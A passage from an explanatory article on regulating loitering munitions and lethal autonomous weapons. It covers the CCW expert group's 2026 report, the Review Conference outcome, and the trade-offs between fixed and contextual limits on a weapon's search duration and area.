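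Two other measures affect whether the limits hold. Sub-paragraph D calls for timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation. A weapon could therefore comply with only a timer or only a radio link, and if it had only the link, jamming would leave nothing to stop the search. Under sub-paragraph C, the weapon must not be able to modify its mission parameters "significantly" without human intervention. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that observers at an online consultation in January objected to that word. If the parameters include the end time, one government might consider a ten-minute extension insignificant even for a weapon searching next to a school.

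Some of the observers also objected that the draft recommends legal reviews, testing and training instead of requiring them. The same objection applies to the limits on duration and area, since the word "should" leaves a state free not to apply them.

### What the experts adopted in September 2026

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), paragraph 25 of the report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target and cause "loss of life" without an operator intervening.

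The description determines which searches any limits would apply to. According to United Nations transcripts of the session before adoption, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, explained that it covers a weapon that is given a category of targets and chooses among them. He distinguished this from an attack in which the people carrying it out have themselves picked out a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation. In the six-hour example, the officer may have in mind the four armoured vehicles in the pictures, but the munition will attack anything with a similar heat pattern, so it chooses within a category.

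Earlier drafts described the components as "functionally integrated", while the final version says only that they operate together. EJIL: Talk! argues that a loose network of sensors, software and weapons could now count as one system, and that its make-up could change from one strike to the next. This makes it harder to say what a limit on duration applies to. A network might search a region for a month while each munition it launches flies for only 20 minutes. If the limit applies to the munition, it doesn't restrict the month-long search, so the judgment about what the network may attack could be a month old.

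Paragraph 36 contains the provisions on human control. In its comments on the August draft, the ICRC (2026) welcomed four sub-paragraphs there as practical guidance on how to exercise judgement and control. States then rewrote parts of the draft during the final week. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation said it preferred the original paragraph 36 but could support a new version with an Irish amendment.

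The largest changes came on the last day, in a meeting closed to cameras and civil society observers. Tan writes, citing the Post, that US and Russian diplomats pushed through the removal of several safeguards. These included requirements that the weapons operate predictably and reliably, that users consider ethics, and that people review AI-identified military targets before a strike. Each country brought roughly ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) also emphasizes the loss of human review.

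That deletion matters most for a long search, because a review just before the strike would have renewed the judgment. Without that review, the rules must rely more on limits on duration and area to keep the judgment from going out of date.

Those accounts do not cover what happened to the December wording on duration, geographical scope, number of engagements and perimeter. The published list of deletions does not include these limits, which is weak evidence that some version of them remained. A few hours before adoption, Türkiye said it understood paragraph 36(d) to allow autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person had authorised beforehand. Paragraph 36 therefore still had several sub-paragraphs, and one apparently dealt with such parameters. Türkiye did not include paragraph 36 in its examples of paragraphs worded as obligations, but it said the list was incomplete.

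Türkiye did include paragraph 32, which in the August draft prohibited using weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit. If that rule survived in the same form, it indirectly restricts long or wide searches, because beyond some duration or area nobody can anticipate the result. However, the ICRC had presented this prohibition as working together with the requirements of predictability and reliability, which were reportedly deleted.

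In den Bosch called the report "a monumental result" at a meeting the next week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. At the same meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs were gone, but it still wanted to negotiate on what remained. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch likewise considers the report incomplete but a sufficient foundation for a treaty.

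### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November, then had to decide what to do with the report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 on a new protocol. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, notes that they did not specify any restrictions. The Peruvian diplomat who was to chair the relevant committee suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

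A clear majority at the conference backed the 2028 deadline, but the CCW decides by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that the wording was weakened during the last night. At about 2:00 on Saturday 21 November, the text still called on states to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone, reportedly because Russia objected. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

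The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to do this. Jurist reports that states will decide only after the drafting whether the result should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Limits on duration and area are restrictions, so the instrument could still include them, but the group has no instruction to add any, and any it does add may not be binding.

Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

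### Who wants binding rules

Support for a treaty is broad. Automated Decision Research, the monitoring project of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, counts 130 states that have at some time expressed general support for a binding instrument. Its *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) also counts 76 that wanted to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, 70 of them parties to the CCW. Those statements referred to versions of the text that predate the September deletions. At the Review Conference, the campaign recorded 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. The figures differ because they measure different commitments and because some of the 130 states are not among the CCW's 128 parties.

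The states most active in the talks are more divided. Automated Decision Research found that, of the 26 states that spoke most often in March 2026, 13 supported a legal instrument, eight did not, and five had not declared a position.

The United States preferred voluntary norms at the Review Conference. Russia told the September meeting that existing law fully applies to these weapons and that it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions. It also said states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control. On this view, any international limit on the length of a search would be wrong in principle, because each state should decide that for itself. Türkiye said the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument and that the references to human control create no new legal standard.

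Two other permanent members of the Security Council took less definite positions in September. China said it supported developing rules within the CCW and wanted a mandate that all could accept. The United Kingdom welcomed the report and asked for a broadly supported way forward, but did not call for a treaty.

### Has anyone proposed a number?

None of the main proposals contains a figure in hours or square kilometres. The table compares them with the rules already in force.

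| Rule or proposal | Limit on time | Limit on area | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague Convention VIII | One hour after control ends, for unanchored contact mines | None | Treaty |
| Amended Protocol II | 30 days, with a backup by 120 days, for certain anti-personnel mines | A marked, guarded and closed-off area for mines without timers | Treaty |
| Directive 3000.09 | Whatever the commander and operator intend | Whatever the commander and operator intend | US policy |
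| December 2025 rolling text | Duration, without a figure | Geographical scope and a defined perimeter, without a figure | Draft, worded as "should" |
| ICRC proposals | An explicit limit, without a figure | An explicit limit, without a figure | Proposed treaty |

The ICRC uses "explicit limits" to mean that a treaty should require users to restrict duration and area. Amoroso's proposal comes closest to a numerical limit, because it would let planners settle proportionality in advance only for weapons that cannot loiter, which in effect sets the permitted loiter time at zero.

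### What a fixed cap gets wrong

The earlier models show why negotiators would struggle to choose a number. For three places, the table gives the search area at which the chance of a wrongful attack reaches 18% if there are no real targets, and the time after which an empty spot has an 8% chance of being occupied. In the busy place, false targets are as common as in the earlier city example, and people come and go as often as beside the busy shop. In the quiet place, there is one false target per 1,000 square km, and people come and go a tenth as often as in the wood. In all three places, the munition attacks one in ten of the false targets it meets, so in the quiet place it makes one wrongful attack per 10,000 square km on average.

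| Place | Area for an 18% chance of a wrongful attack | Time for an 8% chance that someone has arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Busy | 0.2 square km | 6 minutes |
| The six-hour example | 20 square km | 1 hour |
| Quiet | 2,000 square km | 10 hours |

No single cap on area and duration would suit both the city and the sea, because one strict enough for the city would make the weapon useless at sea. A treaty that limited every search to 20 square km and one hour would still allow a search of the busy city that would almost certainly end in a wrongful attack if there were no real target to find. It would also forbid a search of 200 square km in the quiet sea, where the chance of a wrongful attack is only 2%.

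States could set separate caps for cities, farmland, desert and open sea. They would then have to agree on where a city ends and how to treat a village among fields. These categories can also go out of date, since arriving refugees can make farmland one of the most crowded places in a country within days.

Commanders may also treat a cap as permission. If the rule allows an hour, they may stop asking whether ten minutes would be enough. A treaty could state that the cap does not excuse anyone from the ordinary rules on attacks, but a numerical limit is easier to remember than a duty to consider what each attack requires.

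Users could get around some caps without breaking them. Six munitions that each search for an hour, launched one after another, can keep an area under search for six hours. This is harmless if an officer looks at new images before each launch, as with a renewable authorisation, but not if the launches follow a schedule set at the start of the day.

### What a flexible standard leaves unchecked

Still, people can check whether a user has kept to a fixed cap. If the unit's log shows that a munition was activated at 08:00 and it strikes at 13:00, it has exceeded a one-hour limit. An investigator doesn't need to know what the officer believed or how busy the village was. Soldiers can also learn the rule quickly.

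Outsiders would still have trouble enforcing such a time limit. They may learn the time of an explosion from witnesses, but usually only the attacker knows the time of activation. Inspecting the weapon would help less than it does with mines, where the timer is part of the design. A munition that needs an hour to reach its search area and may search for one hour has to carry fuel for two hours. An inspector can't tell from the fuel capacity how the user will divide that time between travel and search, and a limit set in software can be changed between flights.

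A contextual standard fits all three places in the table. It would let the officer search the quiet place for hours and the busy one for minutes or not at all, and could account for a market day or a new front line. But investigators need the pictures the officer saw, their age, the known pattern of civilian life, and the weapon's error rates to decide whether the officer could "adequately" anticipate the effects. Armed forces rarely release this information, even about a strike on a single known building such as the Minab school.

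The directive's standard is easier to check in one respect, because a commander's intentions can be written down. If the order sets a 14:00 deadline and a boundary, a strike after that time or outside that boundary clearly fails the standard. The clause doesn't help determine whether those limits were sensible.

### Combining the two

A rule could require officers to record, before activating the weapon, when the search ends, where its boundary lies, how old their information is, and why the limits suit the place. States would not have to agree on numerical limits. Investigators from the same armed forces could check first whether the weapon kept to the recorded limits and then whether those limits were reasonable. The record would also make it harder for an officer to claim afterwards that a six-hour search was meant to last nine. Outsiders could use the records only if the state shared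 them or a court could demand them.

The mine treaties suggest a second combination. Their fixed periods apply where nobody controls the weapon or keeps civilians out, so a rule for loitering munitions could require the weapon to switch off within, say, an hour of the operator losing the ability to stop it. There would be no fixed time limit while the operator supervised the search. In the six-hour example, where nobody supervises the munition after 08:00, it would switch off at 09:00.

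An enemy could start that clock by jamming the link, but the attacker would still have an hour to find the target. The greater danger is that a working link would count as control even when one operator was responsible for 50 munitions. Such a rule would therefore need a minimum standard of supervision, which itself requires a judgment about context. It would also need a separate limit on area, because a munition can fly far in an hour.

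States can agree on numerical limits by consensus. The parties to the CCW adopted the periods of 30 and 120 days that way in 1996, and allowed states up to nine years to make existing types of mine comply. But by then, negotiators had seen what mines did to civilians over several decades and in many countries. There is no comparable record of when and where strikes go wrong for munitions that search on their own, so there is little evidence for choosing a limit of one hour rather than six.
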